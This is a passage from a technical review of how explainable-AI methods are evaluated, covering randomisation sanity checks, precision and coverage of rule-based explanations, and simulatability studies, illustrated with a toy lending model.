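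But a model can make the same prediction for different reasons. If neither applicant had low debt, the lender would refuse (1,1,0) but still approve (1,1,1) because of her credit history. The attribution and the counterfactual reflect this difference, but the rule "A and B" doesn't, although it is the most stable of the three.

Another test, by Zhang and colleagues, changes only the features that an explanation presents as unimportant. The new explanation should resemble the old one. Credit history has a score of 0 for (1,1,0), but changing it moves the scores by 2/3. The test counts this movement against the attribution, even though credit history does change how much low debt matters.

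Evaluators can also run an adversarial test, in which they search for a small input change that greatly alters the explanation but leaves the prediction the same. This can reveal weaknesses that random changes miss, but a large change in the explanation may also reflect a real change in how the model reaches its prediction.

Similar explanations for different models are just as ambiguous. Spieker and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to compare the top features of similarly accurate models of house prices and wine quality. With SHAP, about 10% to 12% of the pairs of models had different top features. With LIME, it was 3% for houses and less than 1% for wine, although the wine models came from two different families. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature dominates in all these models or LIME smooths over their differences. SHAP's greater variety isn't clearly better, since in most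 pairs with different top features, the models' responses to changes in those features didn't match the disagreement between the explanations.

### Repeated runs and different settings

The exact Shapley calculation for the lender gives the same scores every time, so it passes a test of repeated runs automatically.

Varying the settings is a harder test. For (1,1,0), replacing the all-zero baseline with an average over missing features changes the scores by 3/8 in total. Both versions are correct, so the difference only shows how much a reader needs to know about the settings. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, Graziani and colleagues use such comparisons to choose settings, adjusting them until the explanations stop changing.

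A surrogate can vary between runs without any change in its agreement rate. "Approve if A and B" and "approve if A and C" both match the lender on seven of eight applicants, so a fitting method might pick either at random. The two rules share one of their two conditions and make the same decision for six of the eight applicants, but only the first approves applicant (1,1,0).

Prototype networks use their prototypes to make predictions, so training one again changes the model as well as the explanation. A low consistency score in the framework by Monke and colleagues may therefore mean that the networks learned different things, and each set of prototypes may describe its own network correctly.

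### Randomising the model

Randomisation tests can detect a constant explanation, which scores well on stability tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced randomisation tests for saliency maps, attributions that show a score for each pixel of an image. They had noticed that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. Such a map may outline a bird convincingly but contain no information about why a network recognised it.

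In their first test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random values, one layer or block after another, starting with the layer closest to the output. They compared each new map with the original. In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They used several networks, including Inception v3, a large image classifier.

The second test randomises the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its predictions on new images were then no better than guesses. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If an explanation of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

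The gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass. Randomising the parameters hardly changed Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, or Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

For methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the result depended on the measure of similarity. The bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks had random parameters, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. The correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The weighted sum 2A + B + C can show why. For applicant (1,1,0), the contributions are 2, 1 and 0. With random weights of −3, 1 and 2, they become −3, 1 and 0. Credit history still contributes 0 because the applicant has none.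 The rank correlation between the two sets of contributions is 1 for the absolute scores and −0.5 for the signed ones.

Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on the distance measure. Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images, placed it close to the two methods that failed. The choice of measure is therefore a problem within attribution too.

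### Criticisms and repairs

An attribution map that stays the same when the network's parameters are randomised may still contain some information. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an untrained network can pick out structure in an image because of its architecture. An explanation that ignores the parameters might describe this architecture, but it wouldn't help someone find out what the network had learned.

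*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results also depend on the data. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained separate networks to recognise different objects in the same images. On these tasks, both the ordinary gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the test did not favour either method. In an image with a single object, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps because there is little besides the object to highlight.

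Dembinsky and colleagues describe several modified versions of the randomisation test. Hedström and colleagues average the results over noisy copies of each input to make them less erratic. Sixt and colleagues leave the parameters unchanged and insert random activations at one layer.

Kindermans and colleagues reverse the test by shifting the input data and adjusting the network so that its internal calculations and outputs stay the same. The explanation should then stay the same too. The lender could run a similar test by coding high debt, rather than low debt, as 1 and adapting its rule to match. The all-zero baseline would then describe someone with low debt, so applicant (1,1,0) would differ from it only in her income. Her scores would change from 1/2, 1/2, 0 to 1, 0, 0, although every applicant would get the same decision as before. The randomisation test misses this problem because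 any change in the explanation counts as a pass.

Sensitivity to parameters can also help someone hide how a model works. Dimanov and colleagues changed a model in ways that greatly altered its explanations but hardly affected its predictions. An explanation should therefore respond to parameter changes that affect the model's behaviour, and ideally not to others. The distance between explanations doesn't distinguish these two kinds of change, so an evaluator also needs to check the predictions.

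Evaluators still use the original test within attribution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both forms of it to networks that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the parameters of an image classifier and compared the maps using Pearson and rank correlation. Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, showed more similarity.

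### From pixels to training examples

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applies parameter randomisation to another family of explanations, those that justify a prediction with a similar training example, as in "this is a cat because it resembles an earlier picture of a cat". Dembinsky and colleagues list this kind of transfer as plausible but unreported, although the paper appeared five years before their review.

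To apply the randomisation test to example-based explanations, the evaluator needs a relevance measure that ranks all the training examples for a given input. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the examples with a trained model and again with a randomly initialised one, then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. A value near 0 means that the ranking depends on what the model has learned. They tested 14 relevance measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with ten repetitions of 500 inputs each.

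Seven measures passed. Of those that failed, three compare raw inputs without using the model, so their correlation is 1 by definition. The other four use the network's hidden layers but had correlations above 0.7 on handwritten digits and vehicle data. Their correlations were close to 0 on the main image and text datasets, so this result also depends on the data.

Hanawa and colleagues added two tests of plausibility. The most relevant training example should belong to the predicted class. It should also belong to the same subclass, which they tested by randomly merging the original classes into two larger ones. These are the average success rates for five of the measures:

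| Relevance measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw inputs | failed | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the last hidden layer | passed | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity of all hidden layers | failed | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | passed | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A few training examples have extremely large gradients, and influence functions picked them as the most relevant for many different inputs. Cosine similarity avoids this because it compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their magnitude. This helps explain the results for gradients.

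Influence functions depend on the model but often produce implausible examples, while comparing all hidden layers produces plausible examples but fails the randomisation test. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients because it was the only method that did well on all three tests. However, the class tests are arguably unfair to influence functions because they estimate a training example's effect rather than its resemblance to the input, and an example from another class can have a large effect.

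Stability and randomisation tests carry over well from attribution to example-based explanations because rankings of training examples can be compared using the same rank correlation as rankings of pixels, and random rankings have an average correlation of 0 in both cases. But users usually see only the top of the ranking. If two models rank ten training examples identically except that the first two are swapped, the correlation is 0.99, but a user who sees only the first example gets a different explanation.

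### Randomising the lender

If evaluators randomise the model behind a surrogate or a counterfactual, the similarity measure also needs a baseline. Suppose an evaluator replaces the lender's eight decisions with coin flips. A new surrogate that copies these random decisions perfectly will still agree with the old one on half of the applicants, on average.

Suppose a counterfactual method explains applicant (1,1,0) by trying (1,0,0) first and returning it if the two decisions differ. After the coin flips, they differ with probability 1/2, so the method returns the same counterfactual half of the time. It still depends on the lender, because it checks the new decisions in every case. A method that follows the model should therefore produce an agreement rate of 0.5 here, whereas a rank correlation of 0.5 would suggest that much of the explanation had survived randomisation.

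A method that generates new random scores in every run would pass the randomisation test but fail on repeatability. Even passing all the tests together doesn't establish faithfulness. An attribution could do so by giving credit history a score of 1 if the lender approves the applicant, and giving only zeros otherwise. Its scores are the same for (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), they don't vary between runs, and after the coin flips they change for every applicant whose decision changes. Yet applicant (1,1,0) would conclude from them that the lender approved her for a long credit history, which she doesn't have.

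## Where do rule-based surrogates belong, and how should they be scored?

Suppose the lender tells applicant (1,1,0), "We approved you because you have a steady income and low debt." She could read this as a list of the two features that mattered, which would make it an attribution. She could also read it as a rule that holds for everyone with both features, or as the lender's entire policy, which would make it a surrogate. Each reading needs a different metric, and the best-known methods for producing such explanations don't settle which reading is right.

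### How the methods work

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. It makes altered copies of the input with some features missing, runs the task model on each copy, and fits the linear model to the results. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the linear model receives only a 1 or a 0 for each feature, meaning "present" or "missing", and its weights become the feature scores. For applicant (1,1,0), let missing features take the value 0 and let all eight combinations count equally. The linear model is then:

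g = −1/4 + 1/2 × (A present) + 1/2 × (B present) + 0 × (C present)

In practice, LIME uses a sample of copies and counts those close to the input more heavily, so its weights could differ from these.

Anchors, a method from the developers of LIME, explains a prediction with a rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines an anchor as a rule that the input satisfies and that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. The search adds one condition at a time, choosing whichever makes the prediction most certain, and stops when, say, 95% of the inputs that satisfy the rule get the same prediction. It estimates these percentages from samples. For applicant (1,1,0), the lender approves 3/4 of applicants with steady income, 1/2 of those with low debt and 1/4 of those without a long credit history. The search therefore starts with steady income.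 Adding low debt raises the share to 1, so the anchor is "A and B".

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) presents BETA, which produces a global set of rules in two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients over 50, and inner if-then rules give the decisions within it. BETA starts from combinations of conditions that are common in the data, then searches for a selection with few conditions, little overlap between rules, wide coverage and few disagreements with the task model. The user can set the weights of these goals.

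For the lender, BETA could use steady income as the outer condition, with the inner rules "if B, approve" and "if C, approve". BETA counts the outer condition once per rule, so this version has four conditions, but both rules apply to (1,1,1). Changing the second inner rule to "if C and not B, approve" removes the overlap but brings the count to five. Both versions match the lender perfectly if everyone else is refused, so which one BETA selects depends on the weights.

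Tree extraction fits a decision tree to the task model's predictions. The lower splits of a tree normally depend on few examples, because each split divides the data further. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, avoid this by generating new inputs and labelling them with the task model. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the tree converges to the one the same procedure would build without sampling error. In a companion paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, they report that their trees were substantially more accurate than those of several other methods, and at least as interpretable in a user study.

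*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes how a tree can be turned into a set of rules, with each path from the top to a leaf becoming one if-then rule. Every input ends in exactly one leaf, so these rules never overlap and together cover every input. In other rule sets, rules can overlap or leave some inputs uncovered.

### Precision, coverage and overlap

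For a rule r that gives the outcome y, the two basic metrics are:

precision(r) = probability that f(z) = y, for a random input z that satisfies r

coverage(r) = probability that a random input z satisfies r

For an anchor, y is the task model's prediction for the input being explained. Dasgupta and colleagues show that precision then equals their sufficiency measure, if both use the same distribution of inputs.

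High precision alone is easy to achieve. The rule "A and B and not C" has a precision of 1 for applicant (1,1,0), but it covers only her. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version of Anchors, says that the method therefore returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough. However, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of Anchors on text, reports that the default code looks for the shortest of these rules instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate and shorter rules tend to cover more. But equally long rules can differ in coverage. If few applicants had a long credit history, "A and C" would cover far fewer people than "A and B".

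Precision, like sufficiency, depends on where the inputs come from. Suppose steady income and low debt always go together, so the only applicants are (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The lender approves both applicants with low debt, so the rule "B" has a precision of 1. When Ribeiro and colleagues generate inputs for tabular data, they keep the values in the rule and take the rest from random rows of the data. This also produces (0,1,0) and (0,1,1), whom the lender refuses, so precision falls to 1/2. The higher figure is better for predicting what happens to real applicants, while the lower one shows that low debt alone doesn't secure approval.

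The difference is larger for images. In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues kept part of a photograph of a zebra and replaced the rest with random images, and the classifier still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time. The resulting pictures look nothing like real photographs, so the 95% measures how reliably the kept part produces the prediction when the rest is random, but not how often the rule would hold for pictures people take.

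Rule overlap is the number of inputs that satisfy both rules in a pair, summed over all pairs. Lakkaraju and Caruana use it, together with the number of inputs that satisfy at least one rule, to measure unambiguity. The measure doesn't distinguish harmless overlaps, such as the one between "approve if A and B" and "approve if A and C", from contradictions. For example, "approve if B" and "refuse if not A" give opposite answers when A is false and B is true. An evaluator should count contradictions separately.

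Zero overlap doesn't guarantee clarity either. In a decision list, only the first rule that applies counts, so there is no overlap by design, but a reader has to rule out all the earlier rules first. Lakkaraju and Caruana asked 33 people questions about rules that approximated a neural network for diagnosing depression:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| BETA's two-level rules | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
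| Unordered rules (IDS) | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Decision list (BDL) | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The decision list did worst even though it had the best possible overlap score. The exact differences are uncertain because the 33 participants were divided among three explanations. The questions were also about what followed from the rules, so the results measure how well people understood the rules, not the network.

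### Do "A" and "A and B" tie?

Suppose two evaluators compare the rules "approve if A" and "approve if A and B". One treats each rule as a surrogate that predicts refusal for everyone else, and the other treats each rule as an anchor for applicant (1,1,0).

| Metric | "A" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, refusing everyone else | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Precision | 3/4 | 1 |
| Coverage | 1/2 | 1/4 |
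| Agreement rate, counting uncovered applicants as errors | 3/8 | 1/4 |

As surrogates, the rules tie because each makes one mistake. "A" wrongly approves (1,0,0), and "A and B" wrongly refuses (1,0,1). The lender approves 3/8 of all applicants, so the agreement rate can be written in terms of precision and coverage:

agreement rate = 1 − coverage × (1 − precision) − (3/8 − coverage × precision)

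The second term, the share of wrong approvals, lowers the score of "A" by 1/8. The third term, the share of missed approvals, lowers the score of "A and B" by 1/8.

As an anchor, "A and B" makes no mistake about applicant (1,0,1), because a local rule makes no prediction outside its scope. Adding "otherwise refuse" introduces the mistake and turns the anchor into a different explanation. "A" still makes a wrong prediction for (1,0,0), which is within its scope.

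Which anchor is better depends on the required precision. At 0.95, only "A and B" qualifies, but at 0.7 both do, and "A" is better because it covers twice as many applicants. *CFIRE* (2025), which merges local explanations into global rules, reports precision together with the F1 score as a joint measure of errors and coverage. If F1 combines precision with the share of approvals that the rule covers, "A" scores higher, with 6/7 compared to 4/5 for "A and B".

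Evaluators can thus get a tie or a win for either rule from the same eight decisions. They should report precision and coverage separately, and state what they assume about uncovered inputs. BETA gives such inputs a default answer, which is the task model's most common prediction among the training examples that no rule covers. In the depression data, the rules covered 95% to 98% of people, so the default could affect the agreement rate only slightly. If the rules had covered 40%, the default could have accounted for most of the score.

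### Are LIME and Anchors attributions?

According to Markus and colleagues, Guidotti and colleagues class LIME and Anchors as attribution methods because people use the resulting local models to find out which features matter. Markus and colleagues argue instead that both methods belong in the model-based family because they output local models, and that a model-based explanation can always generate other kinds of explanation.

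The argument from use is convincing for LIME. If the lender shows applicant (1,1,0) only LIME's weights, she sees 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same scores that Baseline Shapley gives her. She couldn't tell which method produced them, so it would be odd to test them in two different ways. The argument is weaker for Anchors. The applicant can read two features off the rule "A and B", but she also learns which values they must have and whom the rule covers. People can also read features off a global decision tree, but that doesn't make the tree an attribution.

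The argument from output, by contrast, covers too many methods. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Han and colleagues, who showed that eight attribution methods all approximate the task model near an input with a simpler model. The methods differ in how they define "near" and how they measure error. The eight include LIME, Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods. If fitting a local model made LIME model-based, SHAP would be model-based too, yet Markus and colleagues classify it as attribution.

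Anchors also fits the definition of model-based explanations only partly. These explanations are supposed to be complete, but an anchor is complete only within its scope. For example, the anchor "A and B" can't be used to compute an output for (1,0,1), which falls outside that scope.

It makes more sense to classify an explanation by what the reader receives than by the method that produced it. LIME's weights alone are an attribution, but they become a local surrogate when presented with the constant −1/4, the neighbourhood and a threshold for approval. An anchor is a rule with a limited scope, so precision and coverage suit it better than deletion tests or a global agreement rate. Dasgupta and colleagues divide the methods in much the same way, grouping LIME with feature scores and Anchors with decision trees.

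Researchers have scored LIME as both a surrogate and a rule. Lakkaraju and Caruana combined several of its local models into a global explanation and measured how often it agreed with the original model. LIME needed about 20 local models to reach 85% agreement, while BETA needed five groups. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME's precision and coverage with those of Anchors on census and hospital data. LIME has no explicit scope, so they assumed that an explanation covers every input within a chosen distance, and varied that distance. Anchors had higher precision at every level of coverage.

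This comparison partly tests the distance measure. LIME did especially badly on the hospital data, which had more features, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that this makes distances less informative. Still, a reader of LIME's scores also has to guess where they apply, and may well guess worse than the researchers did.

### What is lost in a list of features?

Comparing Anchors with attribution methods usually requires turning rules into scores. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) does this with a simple formula:

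score of feature i = 1 − (number of samples that meet the rule's condition on feature i) / (number of all samples)

For "A and B", half of the eight applicants meet each condition, and everyone counts as meeting the condition on credit history because the rule doesn't have one. The scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which again match the Shapley scores for (1,1,0). But the formula uses only the data and the rule, and it measures how unusual a fact is, which may have little to do with that fact's part in the decision. If 90% of applicants had steady income and 50% had low debt, independently of each other, the scores for those conditions would be 0.1 and 0.5, although the lender's policy would be the same and this applicant would still need both.

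The scores also lose the direction of each condition. The anchor for the refused applicant (1,0,0) is "not B and not C", which gives scores of 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Someone who sees only these numbers can't tell whether high or low debt led to the refusal.

A real anchor can lose even more when it is reduced to a feature. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) gives an example from health records: if the field "M Best" has the value 1b, the model predicts death, with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. Keeping only "M Best" discards the value, the prediction, the precision and the coverage, and a deletion test on this feature would measure none of them.

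For text, the loss can be smaller. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) presents an anchor as a list of words. The rule's condition is that every listed word occurs, so readers can recover the rule from the list if they know it represents one. Otherwise, highlighting "not" and "bad" in a review could mean that the two words together guarantee the prediction, or only that they had the highest scores.

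Researchers also convert in the other direction, from attributions to rules. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) does this by setting a range of values for the important points in a series. It then measures coverage and "confidence", the share of covered test examples with the expected prediction, which is the same as precision. A rule with very narrow ranges may cover only the example it came from and get perfect confidence. Both metrics therefore depend on the choice of ranges as well as the attribution, so a poor score could come from either.

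### How do rule methods score in practice?

In a comparison of six rule methods on eight datasets, *CORTEX* (2025) reports "completeness", apparently the share of inputs that the rules cover, alongside fidelity. These are the results for four of the methods on page_blocks, a dataset about the layout of documents:

| Method | Completeness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| REFNE | 0.353 | 0.343 |
| RxREN | 1.000 | 0.111 |
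| TREPAN | 1.000 | 0.936 |
| CORTEX | 1.000 | 0.979 |

REFNE and RxREN both have low fidelity, but probably for different reasons. If the fidelity scores count uncovered inputs as errors, REFNE's rules agree with the task model on about 97% of the inputs they cover, but they cover too few. RxREN's rules cover every input and mostly disagree with the model. A user could still rely on REFNE's rules where they apply, but could not tell this from the fidelity scores alone.

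Rule length can mislead in the same way. On mushroom data, the average rule has 19.2 conditions with TREPAN, 3.6 with CORTEX and 0 with REFNE. REFNE looks simplest, but its completeness is also 0, so it has no rule that applies to any input.

A method can do better on both fidelity and size. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods, AXSGC and LogicXGNN, that explain how a simple graph network classifies the nodes of a graph:

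| Dataset | AXSGC | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% with 77 rules | 78.6% with 318 rules |
| PubMed | 99.9% with 31 rules | 69.7% with 153 rules |
| BAShapes | 100% with 6 rules | 100% with 4 rules |

AXSGC scores best on Cora and PubMed regardless of how much weight simplicity is given. But 77 rules are a lot to read, and the total doesn't show how many a person would need to explain one prediction.

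Local rules more often involve a trade-off between precision and coverage. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares its rules with those of two other rule methods, Anchors and PyXAI. PyXAI's rules were almost always perfectly precise, and those from Anchors exceeded the required minimum of 0.95. The paper's own rules mostly had a precision of 0.8 to 0.9 for two of the model types. For one of these, LightGBM, they covered more inputs than the Anchors rules on every dataset where the comparison was possible. Part of the difference arises because Anchors enforces a minimum precision and the new method doesn't, so comparing coverage at the same precision would be fairer.

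*MiSS* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for models that classify three-dimensional shapes. Its rules were more precise than those of Anchors but had lower coverage. Coverage in that paper is the share of altered versions of one object that contain the selected parts, not the share of other objects to which the rule applies. If each part had an independent 1/2 chance of being present, any rule with three parts would have a coverage of 1/8, and coverage would depend only on the number of parts. These coverage figures therefore aren't comparable with the 0.22 from the health records.

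A set of rules can also score well overall while containing a bad rule. Suppose one rule covers 2% of inputs and matches the model on only half of them, while the other rules always match it. The set has a fidelity of 99%, but anyone who receives the bad rule gets an explanation that is wrong half the time. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts rules from groups of decision trees, therefore reports the fidelity of the whole set separately from the reliability of each rule. It compares each rule's stated probability with its precision on data not used to build the rules. A rule with a stated probability of 99.9% based on a handful of examples may be much less precise on new ones.

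Little work has focused on evaluating rules so far. Dembinsky and colleagues list a 2024 survey by Awal and Roy that covers only rule explanations and contains six metrics, grouped under reliability and consistency.

### Examples that are also models

A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the most similar stored examples. Markus and colleagues count it among the readable task models, which makes it model-based, although it explains its predictions with examples. An evaluator can run it to test it as a model, and can also check whether the examples are typical or easy to understand.

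Prototypes can also be scored with the metrics for rules, as Dasgupta and colleagues suggest. If the prototype (1,1,1) covers every applicant who differs from it in at most one fact, it has the same precision and coverage as the rule "A". Each makes one error, the prototype on (0,1,1) and the rule on (1,0,0). The scores also mean the same thing, because both explanations pick out a region and predict approval there. But the comparison holds only if readers know how far the prototype's region extends, and people who see only a prototype usually don't.

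Other methods combine rules with counterfactuals. LORE, for example, fits a decision tree around an input and extracts both the rule for the prediction and the changes that would lead to a different one. The two parts need separate tests because the same tree can give a reliable rule and an invalid counterfactual. For applicant (1,1,1), the surrogate "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" gives the rule "A and B", which has a precision of 1. It also suggests that she would be refused if she took on debt, which is false because her long credit history would still secure approval.

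Methods that measure the influence of training examples are the hardest to place. Markus and colleagues put them in the example-based family because they pick out instances. Zhou and colleagues cite the same source on influential training points under both example-based and attribution methods. Both placements are reasonable, because these methods score every training example, as an attribution does for features, but a user may see only the example with the highest score. The full list of scores should be tested by retraining. If users see a single example, the evaluation should also test whether a person can see why it matters.

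### Should all attributions form one family?

In their 2025 position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat three kinds of attribution together. Feature attribution gives scores to parts of the input, data attribution to training examples, and component attribution to internal parts of the model, such as neurons or layers. The techniques are closely related:

| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
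|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove parts | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels apply LIME's approach to training examples instead of features, and COAR predicts the effect of removing a set of components by adding up their scores. The methods also share weaknesses. They require a lot of computation, their results vary between runs, and they tend to miss interactions when they remove one part at a time. Zhang and colleagues hope that solutions for one type of explanation will also work for the others. For instance, several game-theoretic alternatives to Shapley values exist for features but not yet for components.

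Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that the three fields have different goals and have developed well separately. Researchers who use data attribution to select training data need to compare it with other ways of selecting data, and those who use component attribution to shrink a model need to compare it with other ways of shrinking models. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within each field, but they don't see this as a reason to ignore what the fields share.

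The proposal is useful for metrics because a common test already exists, which is to remove the parts with the highest scores and measure how much the model's performance falls. The test has the same meaning for each kind of part, but its results aren't comparable between kinds. If removing ten words from a text, a thousand documents from the training data or one layer from a network each lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, this wouldn't show which attribution was best. The paper supports its case by comparing how the methods work, without an experiment that compares their scores. Rules and counterfactuals remain outside the proposed family because they don't assign a score to each part.

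Datamodels are also hard to place in the three older families. A datamodel could count as model-based because it is a linear model, as attribution because its weights are scores, or as example-based because those scores belong to training examples. Evaluators can test it without choosing a family, because they know it should predict the task model's output after training on a given subset of the data.

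## Can predicting the model serve as a common test?

Unlike a datamodel, many explanations make no predictions that an evaluator could check. Simulatability is how well a person or a second model can predict the task model's output with the help of an explanation. The evaluator collects predictions with and without the explanation and calculates:

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

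The unit is the same for scores, rules and examples, and the evaluator doesn't have to turn any of them into predictions, because the reader does. Suppose a reader knows that the lender refuses most applicants, so she predicts a refusal for all eight and is right about five. She then sees one explanation:

| Explanation | What she might conclude | Correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" | Approval requires both A and B | 7/8 | 1/4 |
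| Attribution 1/2, 1/2, 0 for (1,1,0) | Approval requires both A and B | 7/8 | 1/4 |
| The same attribution | Either A or B is enough | 5/8 | 0 |
| Counterfactual (1,0,0) for (1,1,0) | Low debt decides | 5/8 | 0 |

The attribution's gain is 1/4 or zero, depending on how the reader interprets it. To calculate an agreement rate for an attribution, evaluators had to choose a threshold themselves. In the prediction test, the reader's interpretation is part of the result, which makes sense if the purpose of an explanation is to inform her.

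Simulatability tests come in two versions. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. The changed input may keep the original prediction, whereas a counterfactual explanation has to change it. The choice of changes can favour one family of explanations. For applicant (1,1,0), the reader can use the anchor "A and B" to predict the output if the applicant gains a long credit history, and the counterfactual (1,0,0) to predict it if the applicant takes on debt.

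### An experiment with students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with explanations from all three families. One of their task models classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's weights with the constant, their total and the predicted output, which makes it a local surrogate and not just an attribution
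- a rule from Anchors
- the most similar prototype, with scores for the features that made it similar
- a "decision boundary" explanation, which edits the input step by step until the prediction changes
- a composite of the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions and then predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They studied the same 16 again, now with explanations, and repeated their predictions. Hase and Bansal balanced this test so that anyone who always gave the true label would be right half the time. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for altered inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

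They recruited 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, tested ten of them twice, and analysed 2,166 responses. Without explanations, participants were correct about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for census data. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The dataset columns and the test columns divide the same responses in different ways.

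| Explanation | Reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

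Only two improvements are statistically significant: LIME on census data and prototypes in the counterfactual test. Of 20 estimates, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. But most of the confidence intervals also include a gain of ten points, so the study doesn't show that the other explanations are useless.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. However, no group repeated the test without explanations, so part of the improvement could come from seeing the same inputs a second time. Participants who saw prototypes were also predicting a different model, because the network that supplies the prototypes makes its own predictions. That model may have been easier or harder to predict.

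A correct explanation can fail this test. In one example, the model rated the review "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchors gave "bittersweet" as the only condition. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and didn't help participants.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings on both datasets, although the composite had almost no effect on accuracy for census data. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may be slightly informative or not at all. Ratings of counterfactuals were similarly weakly related to automatic metrics.

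A later experiment was also inconclusive. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues showed each of 30 crowdworkers 40 movie reviews with highlighted words and asked them to predict a model's output for 20 others. Accuracy was 68% with words chosen by LIME, 69% with words chosen by the model's attention weights and 75% with random words. None of the differences were statistically significant.

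### What happens when scores become sentences?

Since studies with people are expensive, researchers increasingly use language models to make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to compare attributions with rationales, the reasons a model writes for its own answer. They explained answers from three language models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, received one model's answer to one question in a pair and predicted that model's answer to the other, with or without an explanation of the first answer.

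To give all the explanations the same format, Hong and Roth turned the attributions into text. A template stated that the model "mainly relies on" the highest-scoring sentence, or named the most important word, or did both. In a further version, a language model rewrote the selected sentence and word more fluently. The rationales were either step-by-step reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's actual answer:

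| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

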